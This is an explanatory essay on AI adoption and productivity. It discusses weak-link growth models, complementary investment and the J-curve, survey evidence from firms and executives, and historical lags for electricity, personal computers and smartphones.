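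The evidence for AI specifically is thinner. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find a steep fall in the price of AI services, which on its own would suggest wide diffusion. But their estimates of how firms substitute between inputs are more consistent with an economy whose output is limited by its weakest tasks and that has not yet invested enough in reorganizing itself. They argue that even a large price fall may add little output if AI keeps expanding in tasks that were not holding production back.

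Jones and Tonetti also use their model to project future growth, with automation speeding up research as well as production. If AI continues historical patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines take over the last weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of them.

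Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this assumption explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. I find the weak-links argument convincing for any AI that leaves people with some necessary tasks. It is much weaker against the forecast that AI will soon do all of them. The history of computers can't settle whether that forecast is right, because computers never came close to doing everything, and adoption figures aren't relevant to it either. The insurer's writers were all using AI, but what mattered was whether anything could speed up the inspections.

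### What the arithmetic leaves out

Both formulas estimate how much cheaper existing work becomes, so they leave out new products, which have no earlier cost to reduce. If a small firm uses AI to make a hearing aid that nobody could make before, a survey of time saved won't record the benefit to buyers.

Critics object most to the omission of faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes its most important channels. It argues that even a mild shift toward computing in research and development could double the rate of productivity growth. A discovery also benefits people who have never used a chatbot, so its value has no fixed relation to the hours people spend using AI.

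The user formula fails when a task is fully automated. Suppose a bank's loan officers use AI to help with mortgage applications, and the bank then hands the whole job to software that runs overnight. The officers' hours with AI drop to zero and the time saved per hour of use becomes infinite, so the product of the two is meaningless. The next survey would also find fewer AI users at the bank than before. The cost version still works, since the bank can compare what the applications cost before and after, at least until automation spreads so far that the change is no longer small.

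## Reorganization and complementary investment in firms

Calculations of time saved hold each firm's way of working fixed. When a company buys its staff a chatbot, some tasks take less time, but the same people still do them in the same order and wait for the same approvals.

Many managers say their companies have adopted AI without reorganizing around it. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner of human resources executives at which one recalled inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what it had bought. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, said that at almost every company, individuals had reported gains that the company could not find in its results. AI had sped up writing code, for instance, but not working out what to do with it. Consultants make money from reorganizing companies, so they have an interest in saying this, but worker surveys also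 find only a weak link between saved time and output.

These companies lack *complementary investment*, the spending on training, data, process redesign and new organization that a technology needs before it pays off. Two changes are complements when making both is worth more than the combined value of making each alone. A firm that makes half the changes can therefore get much less than half the benefit.

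### One price quote, five changes

A hypothetical company cuts metal parts to order. A customer sends a drawing and asks for a price. A sales representative spends an hour writing up the request, and an estimator spends two hours working out the cost from the drawing and similar past jobs. A planner then looks for a gap in the factory's schedule, and a manager approves the price. The work takes less than four hours in total, but the customer waits eight days for an answer because the request sits in a queue at every desk.

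The company gives every employee a chatbot, and the representative now writes up the request in half an hour. In a survey, she would truthfully report that it saves her time. But the customer still waits about eight days, and the company wins no more orders than before.

The firm would probably win more jobs if it could answer the same day, with AI reading the drawing, pricing the work and proposing a delivery date, but that would take five changes.

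| What has to change | In the metal company | What happens if only this stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Past costs go into one database, with one name for each grade of steel | The AI prices jobs from patchy records and gets many of them wrong |
| Process | Routine requests skip the estimator's desk | Quotes wait in the old queue |
| Roles | Estimators take the unusual jobs, and one of them looks after the cost data | Nobody corrects the records, and prices drift away from costs |
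| Training | Representatives learn which drawings the AI tends to misread | They approve whatever it produces, or send everything to an estimator to be safe |
| Rules for checking | Quotes under $5,000 go out after a quick look, and an estimator reviews larger ones | An estimator checks every quote, and the queue is back |

Bad data would do more harm than it seems. If the AI's errors were random, half its quotes would be too high and half too low, but customers would mostly accept the low ones, and the company would fill its factory with jobs that lose money.

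Cleaning the records alone would cost money and leave the estimator's queue as long as before. A manager who tried the changes one at a time and kept only those that paid for themselves might never get past the first. If all five succeed, the factory has to cut more parts than it used to, so the planner's job changes too.

Rules for checking also settle who is responsible for mistakes, a question that holds up some companies more than the technology does. Banks, for example, worry about having to pay when an AI agent uses a customer's account to buy something the customer doesn't want. Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners told Axios that anyone who might be liable is stopping the activity.

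### The productivity J-curve

Cleaning records and rewriting procedures takes people away from work that customers pay for. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out that measured productivity first dips while firms make investments that the statistics leave out, then rises as those investments pay off. They called this the *productivity J-curve*, after the shape of the graph. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three found this pattern among American public companies, for investments such as software and research that need a lot of other spending alongside them.

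A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, each of whom produces $100,000 of output a year. For two years, it moves ten of them from production to redesigning how the firm works. In the third year they return to production, and the new methods raise each worker's output to $110,000.

| Year | Workers making products | Workers on redesign | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Uncounted investment | Output including the investment |
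|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | $10m | $100,000 | 0 | $10m |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9m | $90,000 | $1m | $10m |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9m | $90,000 | $1m | $10m |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $11m | $110,000 | 0 | $11m |

In year one, measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, although everybody works as hard as before. Ten people spend the year writing new procedures, organizing records and training colleagues. The firm's accountants would record a $1 million machine as an investment, but they record the ten people's wages as an ordinary running cost, so the accounts show the same spending and less output. The last column corrects this by valuing the redesign at the output the firm gave up for it.

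By the end of year two, the firm has $2 million of *organizational capital*, the lasting value of its procedures, roles and know-how, but its books show none of it. In year three, measured output per worker rises by 22 percent. Half of the increase comes from the ten workers returning to production and half from the new methods.

Total factor productivity is meant to account for capital, but it is mismeasured when organizational capital isn't counted. It is too low during the redesign, because the organizational capital the firm is producing is missing from output, and too high afterwards, because the same capital is missing from inputs. If the owners need a return of 10 percent a year on the $2 million, then $0.2 million of the extra output in year three is the return on the organizational capital and only $0.8 million is a gain in efficiency. Statisticians who don't know about the asset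 would attribute the full $1 million to efficiency.

The dip can also last as long as the firm keeps redesigning. If ten people had stayed on the project in year three, the other 90 would have made $9.9 million of products. Measured output would still be below its starting level, even though each production worker was 10 percent more productive. A company that rebuilds its methods for every new generation of AI models could look unproductive for years.

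Valuing the redesign at cost assumes that the new procedures turn out to be worth what the firm spent on them. In year two, a firm whose project is failing can have the same accounts as one that is about to benefit. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, replaced many employees with chatbots and then had to hire people back because the quality was poor, which means much of its loss was a real loss rather than an investment. Disappointing productivity figures are therefore weak evidence for a J-curve, since they are also what one would expect if AI didn't work. Testing for a J-curve requires following the same firms over later years.

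### What happened in American factories

McElheran and colleagues looked for this pattern in Census Bureau data on American manufacturing. Their main source was a compulsory 2021 survey of factories, which had a 68 percent response rate. The average plant had about 170 workers and was 29 years old. The researchers also used data on about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and followed firms' growth until 2021.

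This AI predates ChatGPT and included cameras that spot defects, software that predicts when a machine will break down, and sales forecasts. About 23 percent of plants used some form of it in 2021. Forty-three percent of plant managers named cost as an obstacle, 28 percent the difficulty of finding a use for the AI, and 12 percent a lack of expertise. Only about 1 percent named uncertainty over regulations or standards.

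At first sight, plants that used more AI produced more. This advantage disappeared when the researchers compared plants of the same size in the same industry. When they also controlled for management practices, equipment and other technology, a plant one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use, a fairly typical difference between plants, had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity.

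Better-run plants may be more likely to buy AI, and the survey can't capture everything that makes a plant well run. So the researchers also compared plants by whether the manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers hadn't named it used more AI, and the researchers argue that, other things equal, this kind of expertise has little to do with how well a plant runs otherwise. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut productivity by about 44 percent and reduced profit by about $11 million, roughly the average plant's annual profit.

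That estimate applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they happened to have the expertise. McElheran and colleagues don't claim that the loss is typical, and it seems implausibly large for an ordinary factory. The plants in this group were much less likely than average to keep their information in digital form, so their AI probably had poor data to learn from. The comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 gave a loss of around 2 percent, which is more believable for ordinary adopters.

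By 2021, surviving firms that had used AI in 2017 had grown faster than others in employment, sales and labour productivity. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent more growth in labour productivity over the four years. Since the earlier loss was also about 2 percent, many adopters may have done little more than return to where they would have been without AI. The researchers couldn't tell when the gains overtook the losses, partly because they didn't know the year each plant started using AI. They also couldn't follow firms that closed, and if AI projects contributed to some of the closures, the survivors' growth overstates AI's benefits.

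McElheran and colleagues think most of the factories' losses were real, whereas in the original J-curve the invented firm's early loss is mostly an illusion, because an uncounted asset makes up for it. Stocks of half-finished goods rose, which usually means that stages of production are no longer well coordinated. Plants bought more industrial robots and shed workers. An AI system that learns by trying new machine settings will also make some bad parts before it finds better settings.

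Plants at least 25 years old lost the most productivity. They gave up practices that had worked for them, such as having ordinary workers review production figures and know the plant's targets. The researchers attribute about half of the older plants' loss to this. These factories were destroying organizational capital as well as building it. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the friction is worst for established firms.

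A chatbot is far cheaper to try than a machine-vision system and can be installed without stopping a production line, so the early losses from generative AI are probably smaller. But a company that avoids those losses because it has changed nothing also has not made the investment that later gains depend on.

### How far firms have reorganized

Most firms that use AI have not changed much yet. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau's business survey included detailed questions about AI, and about 117,000 businesses replied. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of firms using AI in any business function used it in three or fewer. The survey asked about 15 functions, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52 percent, followed by strategy and computing.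 Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing, where a manufacturer or retailer has most of its costs.

In the same survey, 66 percent of firms that reported any effect on workers' tasks said AI only helped people with tasks they already did. Another 25 percent combined this help with handing tasks to AI or creating new ones. As TechInformed points out, these percentages exclude firms where AI had not changed tasks, so the share of all adopters that have gone beyond this help is smaller. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number.

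Staffing has hardly changed either. In the same survey, 95.7 percent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. These figures include the large majority of firms that don't use AI. Among firms that do, the Census researchers found a tendency to report job cuts, a crude sign of reorganization, at firms that had put AI into more of their functions or had spent money on changing their operations for it. After controlling for these factors, they found no such tendency at firms whose workers merely used AI for their tasks.

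Spending on AI also looks more like buying software than rebuilding a company. In a survey of American firms described by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, subscriptions, services and similar purchases made up 65 percent of smaller firms' AI spending and 54 percent of large firms'. The median firm had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. A firm matching both figures would spend about $300 per employee, enough for a year of chatbot subscriptions and very little else.

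### What executives see

Executives mostly report no effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Somebody was using AI in 69 percent of the firms, but 89 percent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The average effect was 0.29 percent, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. If 89 percent of firms saw no effect, the other 11 percent must have seen a respectable average gain of around 2.6 percent.

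These executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, and those in the United States expected 2.25 percent. They forecast 0.8 percent more output and 0.7 percent fewer workers, so about half of the expected gain would come from employing fewer people. Cutting staff raises a firm's output per worker straight away, but it raises the country's output only if the people who leave find productive work elsewhere.

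The researchers repeated the survey in the summer of 2026 with nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, and revised the paper. In late October, Orrell (2026) reported the new results in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and work.

| | First survey (winter 2025–26) | Revised paper (summer 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% |
| Productivity effect, past three years | 0.29% in total | 0.2 percentage points a year, or about 0.6% in total |
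| Productivity effect expected, next three years | 1.4% in total | 0.6 points a year, or about 1.8% in total |

The reported effect has roughly doubled in half a year. Some of that increase may be real, but the revised survey added Canada, Mexico and South Africa, so the two samples differ and extrapolating from them would be a mistake.

Executives would also struggle to notice an effect of this size. Sales per employee can change by several percent in a year because of prices, orders or a lost customer, and nobody can pick out a few tenths of a percent due to AI. Many of the nine in ten who reported no effect may have had a small one. Their forecasts are harder to interpret. Firms have so far predicted accurately whether they would use AI, but a firm can make that prediction come true by buying a subscription, while higher productivity takes a reorganization that most of them haven't started.

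Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found more positive views in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 corporate executives. On average, the executives credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected a 3 percent gain in 2026, though reported gains varied widely from firm to firm. They also named a lack of workforce training as an obstacle. The productivity figure may be so much higher than in *Firm Data on AI* partly because these executives were asked about the effect of money they had invested in AI, and people tend to think well of their own investments.

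The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, even though its effects are not clear in national data. Executives have an incentive to sound modern on these calls. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, looked at company accounts instead and found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat in the S&P 500 outside the seven largest technology companies. He called this "zero financial payoff," which is an overstatement because a gain of 0.2 points a year would not be visible in his chart.

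### Heavier use inside large companies

OpenAI's own records show much faster change than these surveys do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version employers pay for and manage. The researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and they controlled which data to release, so the study is most reliable on questions where OpenAI has little to gain from the answer.

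They measured use in output tokens, the word fragments a model produces. Between June 2025 and March 2026, output tokens rose about sevenfold across all customers and nearly fourfold among organizations that were already customers in June 2025. If total use in June 2025 is set at 1, it grew by about 6, and existing customers contributed about 3 of that. About half of the growth therefore came from firms that a count of adopters would already have included in June 2025.

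A fourfold rise in tokens doesn't mean that companies got four times as much done, because a model that writes longer answers produces more tokens for the same question. Growth in use accelerated in early 2026 at the same time for long-standing and recent customers. If each firm were gradually learning to reorganize around the tool, growth should have accelerated first among the older customers. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that the cause was something that affected all customers, such as a product improvement.

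People in many different jobs at these companies used ChatGPT, mostly for the same things. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing. Trainees and early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at their firm, while executives sent fewer than average. These patterns show many individuals getting help with their own work. The researchers say the long-run value depends on whether this "dispersed individual use" turns into something the organization can do.

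The study is most useful for showing which companies adopt. The median American public company that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees and revenue of $2.3 billion, compared with 424 employees and $210 million for the median company that didn't. Adopters also had more revenue per worker beforehand. Chatterji and colleagues estimated each company's organizational and other intangible capital with a common method, adding up what it had spent over the years on administration, sales, research and software. Companies that had accumulated more of this capital per employee by 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, were more likely to buy the product in 2024 or 2025. Administrative and sales spending had the strongest link to adoption, but that link halved and lost statistical significance when they left out technology companies and other heavy spenders on research.

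### Does adoption raise a firm's productivity?

If well-organized companies are the first to adopt AI, then adopters will be more productive than other companies even if AI does nothing for them. Economists call this *selection*, and it is the main problem with studies that find a positive link between AI adoption and productivity.

One such study is Colajanni's *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, from Eurochambres, the association of European chambers of commerce. It reports a significant positive relationship between AI adoption and labour productivity in Europe from 2021 to 2025. The relationship was strongest for image recognition and process automation, and most visible in marketing and sales. The analysis used *fixed effects*, comparing each unit with itself over time, which removes any permanent advantage. If German engineering firms have always been productive and have always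 bought new technology early, for example, that alone can't produce the result.

Fixed effects don't remove advantages that change over time. A firm having a good year has higher sales per worker and more money for new software, so the software may not have caused the higher sales. This would be a particular problem in marketing, since firms often spend more on it when business is growing. McElheran and colleagues also used fixed effects, on American manufacturers, and found a loss. The two studies cover different years, industries and kinds of AI, so both could be right, but the method doesn't settle the matter.

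There is good evidence, including the ChatGPT Enterprise study, that adopters were different before they adopted. Yotzov and colleagues also found more AI use at firms that were more productive and paid better. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, showed that earlier investments cause later adoption. During the pandemic, some firms had to offer remote work because competitors for the same workers were offering it. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of remote jobs in 2021–22 raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–24 by 0.4 points. To let people work from home, the firms had built up data systems, cloud access and security, and had hired technical staff and managers, all of which made AI easier to adopt. Those investments could easily have raised productivity by themselves.

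Manufacturing is a partial exception. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI, although its size, management and cloud computing did. So selection can work through digital readiness even when adopters were not already more productive. Selection could plausibly explain a large part of the European result, perhaps all of it, and the European study's design does not rule that out.

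Selection is a weaker explanation for the results of a recent American study. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measured each firm's AI investment by the number of people with AI skills it employed, from machine learning specialists to people who work with AI agents. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. According to *Fact of the Week* (Long, 2026), the difference was about one percentage point a year between 2018 and 2024, which is a lot. If well-run firms did everything better, including hiring AI specialists, the link should have appeared in the earlier decade too.

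Babina and colleagues also read job descriptions to see which AI jobs involved building organizational capital, or durable knowledge about how to make that particular firm work better. Those jobs accounted for the productivity gains. The University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms’ AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* reports that the gains were especially strong at firms that had started with less organizational capital, the opposite of what we would expect if strong organizations were more likely to invest in AI. These findings don't prove cause and effect. A firm may hire AI specialists because it expects to grow, and the boom in technology shares after 2022 gave some firms both growth and the money to hire.

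The study fits the J-curve well, since investment that seemed to do nothing for a decade then began to produce gains. But it provides very little evidence about chatbot users. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Daniel Rock, one of the J-curve's originators, thinks that the AI now showing up in productivity statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is still too new to appear there. If he is right, the best evidence of productivity gains from AI so far concerns a technology that most of today's billion users have never knowingly used.

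### Firms built around AI

A new company has no old procedures to dismantle. A metal-parts company founded today could have one database, same-day quotes and a rule for checking them from its first week, and would never have an estimator's queue. The manufacturing study partly supports this. Younger firms lost less from adopting AI and grew more afterwards, especially startups trying to enter new markets. Firms competing mainly on low cost had no such protection.

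Chatterji and colleagues cite Kim and Koning (2026), who found that startups built around AI are smaller, have fewer layers of management and employ a higher share of engineers than comparable firms. These are the kind of differences one would expect from reorganization, and giving chatbots to the staff of an existing company rarely produces them. However, small size does not show that a startup is more productive, and it may have few employees because it buys services that an older company would perform itself.

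If most of the gains come from companies like these, the pace of those gains will depend on how quickly new firms can take customers from old ones. That can happen within a few years in software, but it will take much longer in hospitals, banking or steel, where a newcomer needs licences, buildings and a lot of money before it can serve its first customer.

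## Adoption speed and productivity lags in earlier technologies

Companies have had to reorganize around new technologies before, and those cases can be used to test whether fast adoption predicts economic impact. If it does, technologies that spread quickly should have raised productivity sooner, or by more, than those that spread slowly. There are only a handful of cases, but economic historians have studied them closely.

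### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, compares adoption speeds by counting from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022.

Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, 20 percent of working-age Americans used a personal computer in year three and 70 percent in year 22. Internet use rose from 20 percent in year two to 60 percent in year seven. Generative AI use had reached 45 percent by year two and 62 percent after three and a half years, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, so generative AI took about half as long as the internet to reach 60 percent.

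Most of that lead dates from the first two years. Since mid-2024 the share of Americans using generative AI has risen by about ten percentage points a year, not much faster than internet use, which rose by about eight points a year between its second and seventh years.

The starting dates are a matter of judgment, and Bick, Blandin and Deming chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. They counted the computer from 1981 because the IBM PC, released that year, was the first computer to sell more than a million units. Three popular home computers, including the Apple II, went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would put 20 percent adoption in year seven instead of year three.

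Generative AI's lead over the computer is also smaller for use at work. In the February 2025 version of the paper, 27 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs in 2024, and 25 percent used a computer for theirs in 1984. Outside work, the figures were 34 percent for generative AI and 5 percent for the computer. The published version reports higher AI use and puts AI ahead of the computer at work, but the gap is still much wider for overall use. Most of what is unprecedented about AI's spread therefore comes from private use, which does little for output per hour worked.

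A quarter of American workers already used computers in 1984, but national productivity growth did not pick up until 1995. This suggests that widespread use of AI may not raise productivity quickly either.

### A century of household technologies

Epoch AI looked further back, using a chart of the share of American households that owned or used various technologies, from electricity and telephones to microwave ovens. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies spread faster, with the time to reach 70 percent falling from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 years in 2000 on Epoch AI's fitted line.

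Extending those trends to 2022 suggests that ChatGPT would take about eight years to reach 10 percent adoption and 13 years to reach 70 percent. Instead, about 10 percent of Americans used it weekly in a little under two years, and 30 percent did about six months later. In the historical data, only the later stages of adoption had been getting faster. The time to reach the first 10 percent had not fallen, so ChatGPT's first two years are the most unusual part of its record.

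Epoch AI points out several weaknesses in the comparison. The fit includes only technologies that reached 70 percent adoption by 2005, when the data end, so it leaves out the internet. The old figures count households and the new ones count people. Epoch AI also had to estimate the number of American users from the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. These weaknesses don't cast much doubt on the finding that ChatGPT spread exceptionally fast. But the chart covers mostly consumer goods and doesn't measure their effects on the economy. Microwave ovens reached most kitchens much faster than electricity reached most homes, but economic historians don't attribute a productivity surge to the microwave.

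### The price of a computer

Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons ignore how long people use a technology and what they use it for. In AI as Normal Technology, they describe how people gradually adopted the internet in the 1990s. The price of a computer put people off at first, but they got some practice at work or at a friend's house before buying one. Dial-up connections were slow and there were few websites, so their use grew along with their skill. People now get each new AI capability the day it comes out, without this preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but that it feels dramatically faster because people constantly have to decide whether to use AI for particular tasks.

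In the 2024 surveys, 21 percent of workers who used generative AI spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it, and another 47 percent spent less than an hour. Nobody asked computer users the same question in 1984. But women were more likely than men to use a computer at work then, because so many secretaries and office clerks had one, and a secretary with a word processor presumably used it for much of the day. The 25 percent figure for computers and the 27 percent figure for generative AI therefore probably represent very different amounts of use.

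A low price makes adoption weaker evidence of a tool's value, but Bick, Blandin and Deming point out that it may also help generative AI spread faster. Whether faster adoption would bring quick productivity gains depends on what delayed the gains from earlier technologies. Cheap access should speed up the gains if firms were waiting until they could afford the equipment, but it removes only a minor obstacle if they were slow to reorganize.

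### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard example of a long productivity lag in "The Dynamo and the Computer", his 1990 paper to the American Economic Association. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* summarizes his argument that although light bulbs had been on sale since 1879, a careful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. A manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery the next year, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

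Factories at the time ran on a single steam engine or water wheel. It turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning until night, no matter how few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a room or the whole factory.

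At first, manufacturers just replaced their steam engines with electric motors. By 1895, the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, had begun using electricity from a dam upriver. The motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. A survey would have counted the mill as an adopter, although nothing had changed on the factory floor.

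Later, in a system called *group drive*, a motor turned a short shaft for each cluster of machines. Each machine got its own motor only with *unit drive*. Managers could then remove the shafts and belts and place machines in the order the work moved. Factories could be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, because the walls no longer had to support the shafts. One department could stop for repairs while the others kept running.

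Factories saved money mainly through the new layout and only slightly on power. Energy made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs by one estimate, while moving materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, according to figures collected in *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025). A factory that kept its old layout would therefore have saved little even if electricity had been free.

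The next table combines horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, with Devine's figures for output per hour.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory horsepower | Manufacturing output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 55% | 187 |
| 1929 | 82% | 322 |

In the twenty years before 1899, when factories used hardly any electricity, output per hour rose by 46 percent. Between 1899 and 1919, electricity grew from a twentieth of factory power to more than half, but output per hour rose by only 28 percent. It then rose by 72 percent in the next ten years. A forecast of faster productivity growth based on the spread of electric motors would have been wrong for two decades before proving right in the 1920s.

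David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found the same break in total factor productivity. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. That breadth suggests a common cause, since a few lucky inventions would have helped only a few industries.

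They give two main reasons why electrification took so long. Most factories had buildings and steam engines that still worked, and replacing them early would have lost money. Buying electricity was also expensive until large generating stations and regional networks brought the price down, mostly after 1914.

But the productivity surge of the 1920s also followed a rise in wages. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. Damron reports that economic historians credit electrification with between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, or roughly 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points a year. That is a very large contribution, but the timing of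 the surge also owed something to events unrelated to electricity.

### How long the lag really was

Recent research has challenged the story of a forty-year delay. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses industry-level data from large urban counties between 1890 and 1940. It compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, both in counties within 70 kilometres of an early hydroelectric plant and in counties farther away. If steel pulled ahead of cigar-making only near the hydroelectric plants, steel's general progress couldn't explain the difference, because it would show up everywhere. Nor could any general advantage of being near a river, because cigar-makers would share it.

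Productivity in power-hungry industries near hydroelectric plants was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920, the productivity gap between industries that needed a lot of power and those that needed little had widened by about 10 percent more in counties near the plants than in other counties. Factories near the plants also reorganized within about ten years, buying more machinery and changing their mix of workers. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, the long lag reappeared. They conclude that electricity raised productivity quickly where power was cheap, and that gains appeared slowly in national figures because most factories did not yet find electricity worth adopting.

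Damron found something similar in records of individual factories in North Carolina. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. By comparing each mill before and after it electrified, he found that electrified mills raised their output and productivity relative to the rest. The extra machinery and energy explained little of the gain.

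He also found that factories running on water power were slower to switch than those running on steam, probably because they had more money tied up in dams and wheels. Factories owned by one person or a partnership were slower than corporations, which could raise money more easily. Being close to a hydroelectric plant helped only within about 30 kilometres.

These studies suggest that productivity gains from electricity took nearly forty years to appear in the American economy as a whole, but perhaps ten years or less in an individual factory with cheap power. The factory estimate is imprecise because much of the data comes from censuses ten years apart. The studies also support a limited version of the claim that adoption predicts impact, since places that electrified earlier gained earlier. But electrifying a factory required a serious investment in its power supply, and most people counted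 as chatbot users have made no comparable commitment.

After the First World War, electricity spread through British factories faster than through American ones, and British factories had caught up by the end of the 1930s, according to David and Wright. Parliament set up a national electricity board only in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 percent a year before the war to 1.9 percent in 1924–37, still far below the American surge. British industry was also losing export markets and struggling with an overvalued pound, so the difference may not be due to electricity. David and Wright think that American firms had more practice in adapting to high wages, and that American high schools turned out workers who could learn new routines easily.

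Japan also electrified quickly, and by 1930 its factories were more electrified than America's. Japanese manufacturing productivity grew by 4.3 percent a year in the 1920s, about twice the rate of the previous decade. Many small workshops had never had steam engines, so electric motors gave them their first chance to mechanize.

### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for decades, but output per hour was growing slowly. By the economist Chad Syverson's figures, American labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1994, 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, and only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015.

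The gain came 14 years after the IBM PC. After ten years at the higher growth rate, output per hour was about 14 percent higher than it would have been at the old rate. Computers probably caused much of this. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the initial speedup, in the late 1990s, to making and using information technology.

The internet's contribution to productivity growth is harder to pin down. Growth sped up in 1995, the year the internet opened to commercial traffic, when very few people used it. Growth slowed after 2004, even as internet use climbed from about 60 percent of Americans towards 90 percent. Perhaps the firms with most to gain from computers had already reorganized around them by then, and a one-time gain in output raises the growth rate only temporarily.

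### Smartphones and social media

Apple released the first iPhone in 2007. Pew Research Center surveys found that 35 percent of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 77 percent in 2016. The share of adults using social media rose from under 10 percent in 2005 to 65 percent in 2015. Few earlier technologies had spread so fast, but productivity growth in those years was among the weakest since the Second World War.

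Smartphones did not necessarily cause the slowdown, which began before the iPhone existed. Syverson found similar slowdowns in dozens of countries, and the size of each was unrelated to how heavily the country produced or used information technology. He also checked whether the slowdown was an illusion caused by uncounted value from free digital services, but published estimates of that value fell far short of the missing output.

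Like chatbots, smartphones and social media spread over existing networks, and people adopted them mostly for private reasons. But a phone mostly helps people communicate and look things up, while a language model can draft a contract or write code. The comparison is good evidence that a technology can spread very quickly without raising productivity, but weaker evidence that this will happen with AI.

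| Technology | Time to wide adoption | Time to a measured gain | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, American factories | About 35 years from first use to half of factory power | Nearly 40 years nationally, perhaps 10 where power was cheap | Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by over 5% a year in the 1920s, up from under 1%; electricity explains a quarter to half of that growth |
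| Electricity, British factories | Later start, then faster than in America | Visible from the mid-1920s | Same measure: 1.9% a year, up from 0.6% |
| Personal computer | 22 years to 70% of working-age adults | 14 years | Labour productivity in the whole economy grew by 2.8% a year for ten years, up from 1.5% |
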